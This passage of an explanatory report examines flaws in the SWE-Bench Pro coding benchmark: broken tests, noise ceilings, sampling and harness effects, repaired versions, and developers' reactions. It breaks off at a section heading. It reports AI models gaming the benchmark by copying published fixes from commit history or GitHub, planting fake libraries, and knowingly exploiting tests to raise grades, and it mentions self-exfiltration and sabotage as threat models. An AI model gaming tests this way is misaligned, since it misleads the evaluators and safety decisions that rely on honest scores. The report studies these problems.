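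## What broken tasks do to scores and comparisons

In its article on the broken tasks, OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public split had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score exceeds the level of around 70% where one might expect honest scores to stop if about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Above that level, the benchmark's noise ceiling, differences between models may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than ability.

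The two figures are compatible, because models can still pass broken tasks, and the best models evidently pass many of them.

### The model behind the 80.3%

OpenAI does not name the model, but the figure matches Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small group of partners in June 2026. Anthropic's system card, the safety and performance report published with the model, lists scores of 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Claude Fable 5, each averaged over five trials. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and hands some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder credited the 80.3% to Fable 5, probably because Anthropic's launch table combined the two models.

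The table below tracks scores on the original benchmark. The dates for February to April come from AI Stats, a website that collects reported results.

| Date | Model | Pass rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% | Scale AI |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56.8% | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | Anthropic |
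| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic |
| By October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.2% | Anthropic |
| By October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% | Anthropic |

These scores come from different test conditions. Scale AI ran GPT-5 in the SWE-agent harness. According to LLM Reference, another site that tracks scores, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 doesn't specify the harness or the set of tasks.

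The starting score of 23.3% was also low for GPT-5. On the benchmark's website, Deng and colleagues list a later run in which GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 36.3% with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. Part of the 57-point rise that OpenAI describes therefore came from more generous test settings, though the rise from 36.3% would still be 44 points.

### How a score can exceed 70%

A simple formula helps to reconcile the scores with the audit. It divides the benchmark into sound tasks, lenient tasks whose tests check too little, and unfair tasks that can fail a correct solution:

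pass rate = (sound share × success on sound tasks) + (lenient share × success on lenient tasks) + (unfair share × success on unfair tasks)

As an illustration, suppose that 70% of tasks are sound and a model solves 95% of them. Another 4% are lenient and the model always passes. The remaining 26% are unfair. To score 80.3%, the model must pass a share *u* of the unfair tasks such that:

0.803 = (0.70 × 0.95) + (0.04 × 1) + (0.26 × *u*)

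The first two terms add up to 0.705, so *u* is 0.098 ÷ 0.26, or about 38%. In the public split, that would mean passing about 72 of 190 unfair tasks.

Nobody has published Mythos 5's success rate on the sound tasks, so the 95% is an assumption. The answer changes with it, and with the mix of faults:

| Sound, lenient and unfair shares | Assumed success on sound tasks | Success needed on unfair tasks |
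|---|---|---|
| 70%, 4%, 26% | 90% | 51% |
| 70%, 4%, 26% | 95% | 38% |
| 70%, 4%, 26% | 100% | 24% |
| 72.6%, 4.1%, 23.3% (OpenAI's agents and researcher) | 95% | 31% |
| 65.9%, 9.4%, 24.7% (OpenAI's engineers) | 95% | 34% |

With the first set of shares, a model that solved every sound task and passed every lenient one would score 74%. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed at least 24% of the unfair tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 89.9%, would have passed at least 61% of them. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, the strongest model passed most of the tasks OpenAI considered unfair.

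### How models pass unfair tasks

Luck explains some of these passes. In the vuls task whose test accepts only `Sample`, a model choosing between that name and `Sample.app` could guess right. A correct guess is more likely when the test expects what most programmers would choose, as in some of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged.

A model can improve its odds of passing by studying the project's conventions. If similar functions in a repository all have names that begin with `fetch_`, a model that follows the pattern is more likely to match a name that the request omits. Programmers need this skill too, so passing this way is partly a sign of ability. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers rejected may therefore have been fair.

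A model can meet more arbitrary requirements, such as the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled, by remembering the original code or by copying the published fix.

Results for each task could help separate these causes, which a total score cannot do. Anthropic averaged five trials, so a 38% success rate could mean that Mythos 5 passed about two-fifths of the unfair tasks every time, or that it passed most of them in about two trials out of five. Inconsistent results on the same task would suggest guessing, while consistent passes would suggest memory, retrieval or a convention the model could infer from the code.

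### What the noise ceiling means in practice

The noise ceiling is easier to understand by looking at where the remaining points are. In the illustration, a model that scores 80.3% has 19.7 points left to gain, of which 3.5 are on sound tasks and 16.2 are on unfair ones. Its developer could therefore raise the score far more by making the model better at matching unstated requirements than by making it better at programming.

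Scores had much more room to reflect ability when the benchmark was new. Even if every task GPT-5 passed in September 2025 was sound, sound tasks worth at least 46.7 points remained unsolved. The faulty tests were already there, but they affected comparisons less because models were failing so many sound tasks.

The faults also cannot explain all of the progress since then. Even if Mythos 5 passed every broken task and GPT-5 passed none, broken tasks would account for only 30 of the 57 points gained, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks. Retrieving published fixes could also have inflated results on sound tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0% when Cursor blocked those fixes, about three times GPT-5's original result.

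The 70% figure is therefore a rough warning level rather than a sharp cutoff. It depends on how many tasks are broken, and OpenAI's two reviews produced different counts.

### When flaws change a ranking

A flaw that affects every model equally does not change their ranking. If all models fail all of the unfair tasks, each score is lower than it should be, and the gaps between models shrink. If 70% of tasks are sound, a 10-point lead on those tasks becomes a 7-point lead overall.

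Models' ranking can change when they differ in how often they pass unfair tasks. Suppose one model solves 95% of the sound tasks and passes 20% of the unfair ones, while a second solves 90% and passes 45%. Both pass all of the lenient tasks. The first model scores 75.7% and the second 78.7%, so the second leads by three points despite solving fewer sound tasks. With these shares, a model that does worse on sound tasks can still score higher overall if its lead on unfair tasks is more than 2.7 times its deficit on sound ones.

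A model might have such an advantage because its training included more of the 11 public repositories, or because it searches for published fixes more often. Cursor's results suggest that the second effect can vary between models, since blocking access to those fixes widened Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 from 12.4 points to 19.0.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that use a command line. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired the tasks and compared the scores of 19 agents before and after. Scores rose by up to 12 points, which suggests that the faults had mostly caused correct work to be marked wrong.

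The ranking hardly changed. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.958. For 19 agents without ties, that corresponds to a typical move of between one and two places. Moves of that size matter little when comparing a strong agent with a weak one, but even a move of one place can change which agent ranks first.

The result may not fully apply to SWE-Bench Pro, because its fixes were easy to find on the web or in the stored project history. Some models look up fixes much more than others and gain more from it, whereas faults that leave models guessing affect them fairly evenly.

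### Sampling error

Even a flawless benchmark gives an imprecise score, because it contains a limited number of tasks. If a model passes a share *p* of *N* tasks, the standard error of its score is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

A score of 80% on 731 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 3 points in either direction. Deng and colleagues publish such margins on the benchmark's website.

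Comparing two models adds a second uncertain score. If the errors in the two scores were independent, a difference would have to exceed about 4 points to be statistically significant. But similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which cancels some of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score. By this rule of thumb, two models near 80% on SWE-Bench Pro need to be about 3 points apart for the difference to be significant.

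Wang separates two sources of this error. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since another set of tasks might have suited one model better. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running the benchmark several times and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, prediction noise was about twice as large as data noise in comparisons between models. If SWE-Bench Pro had the same ratio, averaging five runs of each model would lower the required difference from about 2.9 points to 1.7.

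Mythos 5's 2.5-point lead over Mythos Preview falls between those two thresholds, so it is too small to trust if Anthropic ran each model once, but probably large enough if it averaged five runs of each. The scores of the three OpenAI models released between February and April 2026 differ by at most 1.8 points, which is little evidence of improvement.

Prediction noise is large in coding benchmarks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A developer that ran a model several times and published the best result could gain several points without changing the model.

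The margin of 3 points may also be too small for predicting how a model will do on unfamiliar projects. The formula treats the tasks as independent, but all 731 come from 11 repositories, and a model that does well on one task from a project may do well on that project's other tasks. More runs would give a more precise score on the same tasks, but would not fix this problem or the broken tasks.

### Harness and hardware

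The choice of harness can matter more than sampling error. CAIS tested models in Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives a model a command line and no other tools, and also ran three versions of GPT-5.4 in Codex:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

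The full model leads nano, the smallest version, by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 points in Codex, a gap small enough to be chance. Someone deciding whether the larger model was worth its price would reach opposite conclusions from the two results. CAIS found an even larger effect for the original GPT-5, which scored 25 points higher in Codex.

The harness can also reverse a ranking between companies. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own reports but trails it by 6.2 points in CAIS's Terminus-2 runs. Neither comparison is clearly right, because a shared harness holds conditions constant but may suit one company's models better. When each developer uses its own harness, the comparison is between complete products, and the harnesses contribute to the difference along with the models.

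CAIS had also blocked access to the published fixes, so the gaps in the table cannot all be due to the harness. GPT-5.4 scored 3.0 points lower in CAIS's Codex run than OpenAI had reported. That difference is close to the 3.3 points the model lost when Gupta and colleagues removed the later project history, but it is also within sampling error.

Scores also depend on the computers that run the test. An agent installs software, compiles code and runs tests, and any of these steps can fail if the machine runs out of memory or time. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, compared different allocations of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores were 6 percentage points higher under the least restrictive setup than under the most restrictive one, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

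ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, describes two effects of extra resources across six setups. Giving the agent up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to its work. Beyond that, extra resources let agents solve problems they could not solve before. The first effect makes a score more accurate, but the second makes the test easier, so no resource level is neutral.

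The 6-point figure is for Terminal-Bench, and the figure for SWE-Bench Pro may be larger or smaller. But SWE-Bench Pro has the same weakness, since its grader sometimes ran out of memory or time on Go tasks. CAIS therefore published its settings, which were 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 100 minutes per task.

Two runs with the same named settings may still produce different scores. Anthropic's system card reports that the maintainer of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tested GPT-5.5 in a harness called mini-SWE-agent and got 81%. Anthropic ran the same model, harness and reasoning setting on its own machines and got 83%.

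These effects make the widest gap between reported scores harder to interpret. By October 2026, the best developer-reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 89.9%, while the best on Scale AI's standardized public leaderboard was 61.5%. Morph, which sells tools for AI coding, attributes the gap to harnesses and the choice of task set. But the higher score came from Claude Opus 5.5 and the lower one from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, so some of the 28-point gap may be a real difference between the models.

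### What flawed scores mean for safety decisions

OpenAI says it audits its benchmarks because it uses capability measurements to decide how to release models. It warned in the July article that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In February, it had called tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

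The framework covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets capability thresholds at which a model poses a risk of severe harm. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches one until sufficient safeguards are in place. Coding ability is most directly relevant to self-improvement, where a model reaches the "High" threshold if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

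False negatives are the more dangerous error when an evaluator wants to rule out an ability, because the evaluator has to assume that a model that failed a task could not do the work. If a test rejects correct solutions, a model may have crossed a threshold without its score showing it. In the earlier illustration, a model that could solve every sound task but never guessed an unstated requirement would score 74%, and an evaluator might conclude that it struggled with about a quarter of real programming work.

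False positives make models look more capable than they are. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would, so METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on ability. An exaggerated score could lead a company to add safeguards too early, which is costly but not dangerous. It could also lead researchers to believe a problem was solved and stop working on it.

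SWE-Bench Pro does not appear to have directly affected OpenAI's recent threshold decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April while the recommendation still stood, lists four tests of self-improvement, and SWE-Bench Pro is not among them. The closest equivalent is Monorepo-Bench, in which a model must reproduce changes to OpenAI's own code and is graded with hidden tests. People wrote the prompts and tests, and the code is private, but the design could still allow the prompts and tests to mismatch.

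OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, the day after the retraction, has a new set of five tests that also leaves out SWE-Bench Pro. One test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, and in another the model tries to write faster code for OpenAI's hardware. Tests like these are less vulnerable to unstated requirements because they measure a result that a model can reach in many ways. They are more exposed to shortcuts, and OpenAI prohibits several, such as training a model on the evaluation data.

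OpenAI found a similar fault in a test that counted toward its decisions. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. In the April system card, the best model compared scored only 5.8%, and OpenAI cited the test as part of its evidence on the self-improvement threshold. By July, OpenAI had dropped the test after a review found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

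The low score had therefore made the models look somewhat less capable than they were. OpenAI did not say how many problems were unsolvable, but the error probably did not change the outcome. Even if half the problems were unsolvable, the best score on the rest would have been only about 12%, and OpenAI had other tests to rely on.

OpenAI did use a public coding benchmark in a different safety judgment. In the GPT-5.5 card, it said it had no evidence that the model had the long-range autonomy needed to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage internal research. It based this partly on "proxy evaluations such as TerminalBench" and partly on staff seeing the model lose track of long tasks. OpenAI does not say which version of Terminal-Bench it used. If it was 2.0, the faults that Buchanan and colleagues later repaired could have lowered the model's score by several points, making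 it look less capable of autonomous work than it was.

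## What repairing the tasks revealed

Repairing the tasks is the strongest check on OpenAI's audit because it tests whether missing information caused the failures. A model that failed a task because the request left something out should pass once the missing sentence is added, while a model that lacked the ability should keep failing.

Two groups repaired the public split in 2026. Pujun Zheng and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro Verified in September. Scale AI and the startup Reflection AI released the larger project, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October. Jeff Da, one of V2's two lead authors, also helped create the original benchmark, so the V2 team was partly checking its own work.

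### How the V2 team repaired the tasks

Dan and colleagues began with 40 tasks that had obvious faults. Some gold patches contained test files or test data, and some requests lacked the standard layout.

An automated audit then checked every task's difficulty, whether its tests matched its request, and whether a model could pass by cheating. It flagged 387 tasks, cleared 326 and stopped with an error on the other 18. Engineers revised the flagged tasks and reran the audit on each batch until about 700 of the 731 passed. No edit was enough to fix the remaining 30 or so. During this round the team also cut off network access, because a leading model had copied 351 of its solutions from GitHub.

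The third round used two audits based on different evidence. In the first, a software agent compared each request with the hidden tests and gold patch without running any code, and a person reviewed the problems it reported. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, each in two harnesses, and a language model judged whether each failure was due to the model attempting the task or the task itself. It attributed a failure to the task when the tests had rejected a solution that fit a reasonable reading of the request. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed.

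Together the two audits flagged 200 tasks, which are not the same 200 that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken. A flag meant only that an engineer should check the task.

Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, then judged whether each complaint held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line that settled it. High-priority complaints received a second independent review and a third from the project team. The engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task.

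When a request left out a behavior that the hidden tests check, an engineer added that behavior to the request without describing how the gold patch implements it. When the tests were at fault, the team discarded the task because it did not want to weaken a test to fit the request or write a test's mistake into the request.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from each edited request alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than running a model again, since a model may have memorized the published code and could pass a task that is still unfair.

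It is less clear how many edits went through this check. Dan and colleagues say in their summary that a second engineer verified every revised request, but they describe the procedure as part of the engineers' review, which accounts for 51 of the edited requests in the release. Another 116 came from a final review of the whole set. If those edits didn't go through the blind check, nobody tested whether a newcomer could work from about 70% of the revised requests.

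The team also began grading each solution in a fresh copy of the software environment, with only the model's submitted changes applied. If the grade differs from the one on the model's machine, the harness grades the solution in two more fresh copies and takes the majority of the three fresh-copy results. A model could still include a fake software library in its submitted changes, so the team searches for those separately.

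### What changed, and why the total is 66%

The released version has 642 tasks. The team repaired 391 of them individually and changed the other 251 only through improvements to the shared grading software. It discarded another 89 tasks. The table counts each repaired or discarded task once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the request never states | 119 | 22 |
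| Request contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Request gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading setup or software environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the public split. That is compatible with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, because a repair does not show that a task had been giving wrong grades. For 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files. Many of these changes made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of the project's full test suite. The grader would have judged many attempts correctly without them.

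The 66% also includes changes that did not correct a defect. The "other" row contains 15 requests that the team only reworded and six tasks that it discarded although no complaint about them had held up.

The first three rows, which cover the faults OpenAI looked for, account for 26% of the public split, a little below the results of OpenAI's two reviews. But the repair also suggests that OpenAI's filter missed some faults. Of the 119 requests that gained a missing requirement, 94 gained it only in the final review of the whole set. At least 77 of those tasks had passed through the third round without a flag, even though two audits had examined every task. However, the final review may have applied a lower standard for adding requirements. Most of its additions were short statements of an exact value, order or function signature, and a capable model could have worked some of them out from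 the surrounding code.

An outside comparison suggests that V2 differs from the original more than its makers report. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work on the same code, uses tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro. When V2 appeared, the researchers checked 80 of their source tasks against it. V2 had dropped nine. Of the 71 it kept, 37 had changes only to the wording of the request, 28 had different tests, three had a different gold patch, and three had no important changes.

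Dan and colleagues state that they changed no reference solution and added a check to just one test. Some of the 28 differences could be changes to the list of tests that count toward the grade, which they classify as grading files. The three new gold patches, all in flipt, are harder to explain. The original gold patches fail V2's tests for those tasks. Dan and colleagues also report editing 167 requests, or 26% of the release, but the outside comparison found new wording in at least 52% of the tasks it checked. Changes to the standard template might account for part of the difference. At least for the flipt tasks, a pass on V2 is not equivalent to a pass on the original.

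### Whether failures turned into passes

Changes to the grader provide the clearest evidence because the model's solution can stay the same. If an identical solution gets a different grade, the cause cannot be a better model or a more helpful request. For example, the 44 failures caused by clashes over edited files disappeared under the corrected grader.

Edits to requests give less direct evidence, because the model has to try again with new information. Dan and colleagues report on 27 tasks with repaired requests. In 18 of them, every combination of model and harness had failed before the repair. All of the leading systems now solve 15 tasks, apparently from among those 18, including the vuls task whose hidden test required the name `Sample`.

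Chance is a poor explanation for this result. If all four combinations failed a task, luck alone would rarely lead every leading system to solve it later. Models do sometimes pass on a second try, so tasks chosen because models failed them will look somewhat easier when rerun. Some of the later systems are also stronger than the auditing models, which could account for a few of the new passes, although Claude Opus 5 was tested both before and after the repairs.

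The 27 requests are only about a sixth of those the team edited, and Dan and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. For nine of the 27, at least one combination had passed before the repair, so these tasks were not impossible. This fits the earlier evidence that models pass many broken tasks.

The prediction therefore holds for the tasks the team reports on. The experiment would have been stronger if Dan and colleagues had run the same systems, under the same network restrictions, on the old and new versions of every task, including tasks that needed no repair. They give no overall score for these systems on the original 731 tasks under the new conditions, so the total effect of the repairs is unknown.

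### The new scores

Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems on V2. A system here is a model at a particular effort setting, running in a particular harness.

| Model | Harness | All 642 tasks | Hard split, 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
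| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks after the repairs. That would be surprising if the remaining failures on the original benchmark had mostly reflected hard programming problems. Factors other than the repairs could also explain the score.

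Discarding tasks can raise a score even if no task is repaired. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on the original benchmark, or about 594 of 731 tasks. If all 594 were among the 642 tasks that V2 kept, removing the other 89 would have raised the score to 92.5%. But the model passed about 636 tasks on V2, so removing tasks can't explain at least 42 of its passes. Repairs are the most likely explanation, though Anthropic's harness and settings may also have differed from Scale AI's.

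The choice of tasks to discard could also have favored particular models. One of the audits could detect a fault only when Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 failed the task. It could have missed tests that accepted those two models' solutions but rejected valid ones from Gemini, and Claude Opus 5 finished first. But this bias does not seem to have determined the ranking. The two versions of GPT-5.6 came sixth and ninth, while Kimi K3, which was not used in the audit, came third. The failure-based audit also flagged only 54 tasks, so it cannot account for all 89 discards. Another 33 of the discarded tasks had tests that checked too little, and removing them takes away easy passes.

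Adding detail to requests is a more serious complication, because a model that carelessly overlooks an edge case will do better if the request mentions it, even when the original wording was fair. A pass after the edit therefore doesn't prove that the original request was faulty. The study of cooperating agents gives an idea of how much such information can help. In one part, a single agent had to meet two requests that affected the same code. Letting the agent run the hidden tests while it worked raised the average pass rate on conflicting requests from 60% to 96% across six combinations of open-weight models and harnesses. Some of the increase came from learning about unstated requirements, and some from ordinary debugging with good tests.

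A comparison group could separate these effects. Aggarwal and Hu used one on SWE-bench Verified when they loosened fair tests as well as suspect ones. The V2 team could have added a few accurate details to requests that already seemed complete and measured how much scores rose. The blind re-implementation shows that an edited request contains enough information, but the original may have contained enough too. The team's 18 repairs to requests that gave away part of the solution should have lowered scores slightly.

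Memorization may also contribute to the high scores, since blocking the network does not prevent it. But a model that remembers a fix can use it on both the original and repaired versions of a task, so memorization explains the overall level of the scores better than it explains the change after a repair.

The network restrictions made high scores harder to achieve. Blocking access to published fixes had lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 14 points in Cursor's experiment, yet the systems tested on V2 scored near the top without that access.

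### What made the hard tasks hard

The best systems score close together on the full set, so Dan and colleagues also selected a smaller set of difficult tasks, called the Hard split. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it across their runs. Experts removed three of the 54 candidates.

After choosing the 51 tasks, the team edited the requests of 39 of them (76%). By its own count, it edited no more than 22% of the requests in the rest of the benchmark. The tasks hardest for models were thus more than three times as likely to need clearer wording, which supports Dan and colleagues' view that, as models improve, the remaining failures increasingly come from faults in the tasks. After the edits, Claude Opus 5 solved 50 of the 51 tasks.

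The Hard split separates some systems that have similar scores on the full benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 642 tasks. Its entire lead came from the Hard split, where it solved 46 tasks and Gemini solved 30. On the other 591 tasks, Gemini solved about three more than Astra.

The time limit may have caused some of Gemini's failures. Each model had 50 minutes per task, and Gemini reached the limit in 78 runs. It passed 65 of those with the code it had written by then, but the other 13 make up more than a third of its 33 failures on the full benchmark.

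Small score differences on the Hard split mean little, because each task is worth about two percentage points and a score near 90% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points in either direction. The split also disadvantages any model whose failures helped select its tasks, since some of those failures were bad luck that would not recur on a different set of tasks. Dan and colleagues say that the split cannot separate the top four systems and that ranking them would require harder tasks.

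### The smaller repair project

Zheng and colleagues started with tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty instead of reviewing every task. According to Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro Verified gathered 119 such tasks and revised 102 of them. In 75 of the revised tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required exact text, data types, orderings or boundary behavior that the request had not specified.

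The reports came from users and from outside audits, including OpenAI's. Starting from reports saves a lot of work, but it affects which faults the project finds. Developers are more likely to report a test that rejects a good solution than one that accepts a bad solution, because few people investigate a solution that passes. The large share of overly strict tests is therefore weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. For the same reason, the 629 tasks that the project did not revise are not known to be sound.

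The two teams also repaired tasks differently. Dan and colleagues say one difference between the projects is that they refused to change a hidden test to match a request. Loosening a test lets it accept more valid solutions, but it may then miss mistakes that the old test caught. Adding a sentence to the request keeps the test as strict as before, but it gives every model more instructions to follow and can specify a design decision that the model would otherwise have had to make.

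Zheng and colleagues checked their revisions by running models on the tasks. This is cheaper than paying an engineer to write each solution again, and it can show that a task is possible to pass. A pass is weaker evidence that the request is fair, because the model may have been trained on the original code.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified also blocks websites that host code and hides files left over from the tests. When the team compared one model with and without these leaks, removing them turned 186 passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the score would fall by about 23 points, more than either of the large drops in Cursor's experiment.

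That drop is evidence about leaked answers and does not measure the effect of the 102 revisions. Fixing unfair tasks tends to raise scores, and closing leaks tends to lower them. The difference between an old SWE-Bench Pro score and one from either repaired version combines both effects, so a small difference could hide large effects that offset each other.

### Scale AI's answer to the criticism

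Scale AI has replied to its critics mostly with research. A month before V2 appeared, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks, including the original SWE-Bench Pro. Language models judged whether each pass was legitimate. They recorded a violation only if the log showed how the tested model had exploited the test, that it had done so knowingly, and that it meant to affect its grade.

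On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The most important route to a violation was the project history stored with the task.

These rates are rough because they come from 36 to 104 tasks per model, one bad attempt was enough to count against a task, and the models did not all have the same network access. The language models' judging seems fairly reliable. Two of the researchers separately labeled 39 attempts, and the language models matched them on all 31 where the two agreed on the exact label.

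Luo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs continuing maintenance, because a harmless loophole becomes a problem once models learn to use it. Their results support this for leaked answers. They also show how a model could score lower on the original benchmark for behaving better. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Claude Fable 5, which had a violation on 12 of those 13. Without the published fix, the newer model may have lacked the ability to solve them, or may have written correct solutions that unfair tests rejected.

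In the V2 paper, Dan and colleagues mention OpenAI's 30% estimate once, while describing the project by Zheng and colleagues, and neither accept nor dispute it. The V2 repairs cover only the public split.

They also defend continuing to use a benchmark that the best systems have nearly solved, partly because the high scores are themselves informative. If the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of correctly graded tasks, then small gaps between them on this benchmark do not reflect a difference in ability. This argument is persuasive, and it also casts doubt on many of the rankings that companies based on the original scores.

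Most organizations use cheaper or smaller models than those at the top of the table. Dan and colleagues point out that V2 can still distinguish among these models, whose scores range from 87.2% to 97.5% on the full set and more widely on the Hard split. The full set can distinguish models at opposite ends of that range, but not every pair with adjacent scores.

V2 also lets people compare systems on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with almost the same pass rate. That difference matters more than a point or two of accuracy to a customer who pays by the token. These comparisons make sense only if the passing solutions actually solve the tasks.

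Finally, a company could use V2 to check a new version of its coding product. If the new version fails a task that every recent system solves, something has probably broken. This check works even if the benchmark can't rank the best models and some tests are lenient, as long as correct solutions reliably pass.

The repair did least for tasks whose tests were too lenient. The engineers wrote no new tests for these tasks, so apart from one added check, the team could only discard the ones it noticed. Rajan (2026) later found in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks still accept inadequate solutions.

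## How developers and ranking publishers responded

Artificial Analysis and then OpenAI stopped using SWE-Bench Pro before Scale AI released its repaired version in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, replaced the benchmark with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, about three weeks before OpenAI published its audit. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied the fix from a project's commit history instead of solving the task.

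### How the switch changed the ranking

The index ranks combinations of a model and a harness by averaging their scores on three benchmarks. After the switch, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points. That put it ahead of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, at 73, and one point behind Claude Code with Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro component, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. If the components had equal weight, as they do now, a DeepSWE score of 64 would explain the whole rise:

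(64 − 31) ÷ 3 = 11 points

The score of 31 is far below the 58.6% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5, probably because the tasks differed. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists the component as "SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA", a name that suggests it uses a selection of the harder tasks.

DeepSWE was in the index for only four months. The third component, questions about how a repository's code works, has remained throughout, though its grading has changed.

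| Period in 2026 | Benchmark for writing code changes | Terminal-Bench version |
|---|---|---|
| May to June | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | 2.0 |
| June to September | DeepSWE | 2.0, then 2.1 |
| September to October | DeepSWE v1.1 | 4.0 |
| October to November | FrontierCode 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Since November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 4.1 |

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September model, quotes version 1.4, in which Claude Opus 5 has 68.1 points, GPT-6 Astra 67.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.1. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results that used the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-6 Astra led these with 62 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 55.

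### Whether OpenAI dropped a test it was losing

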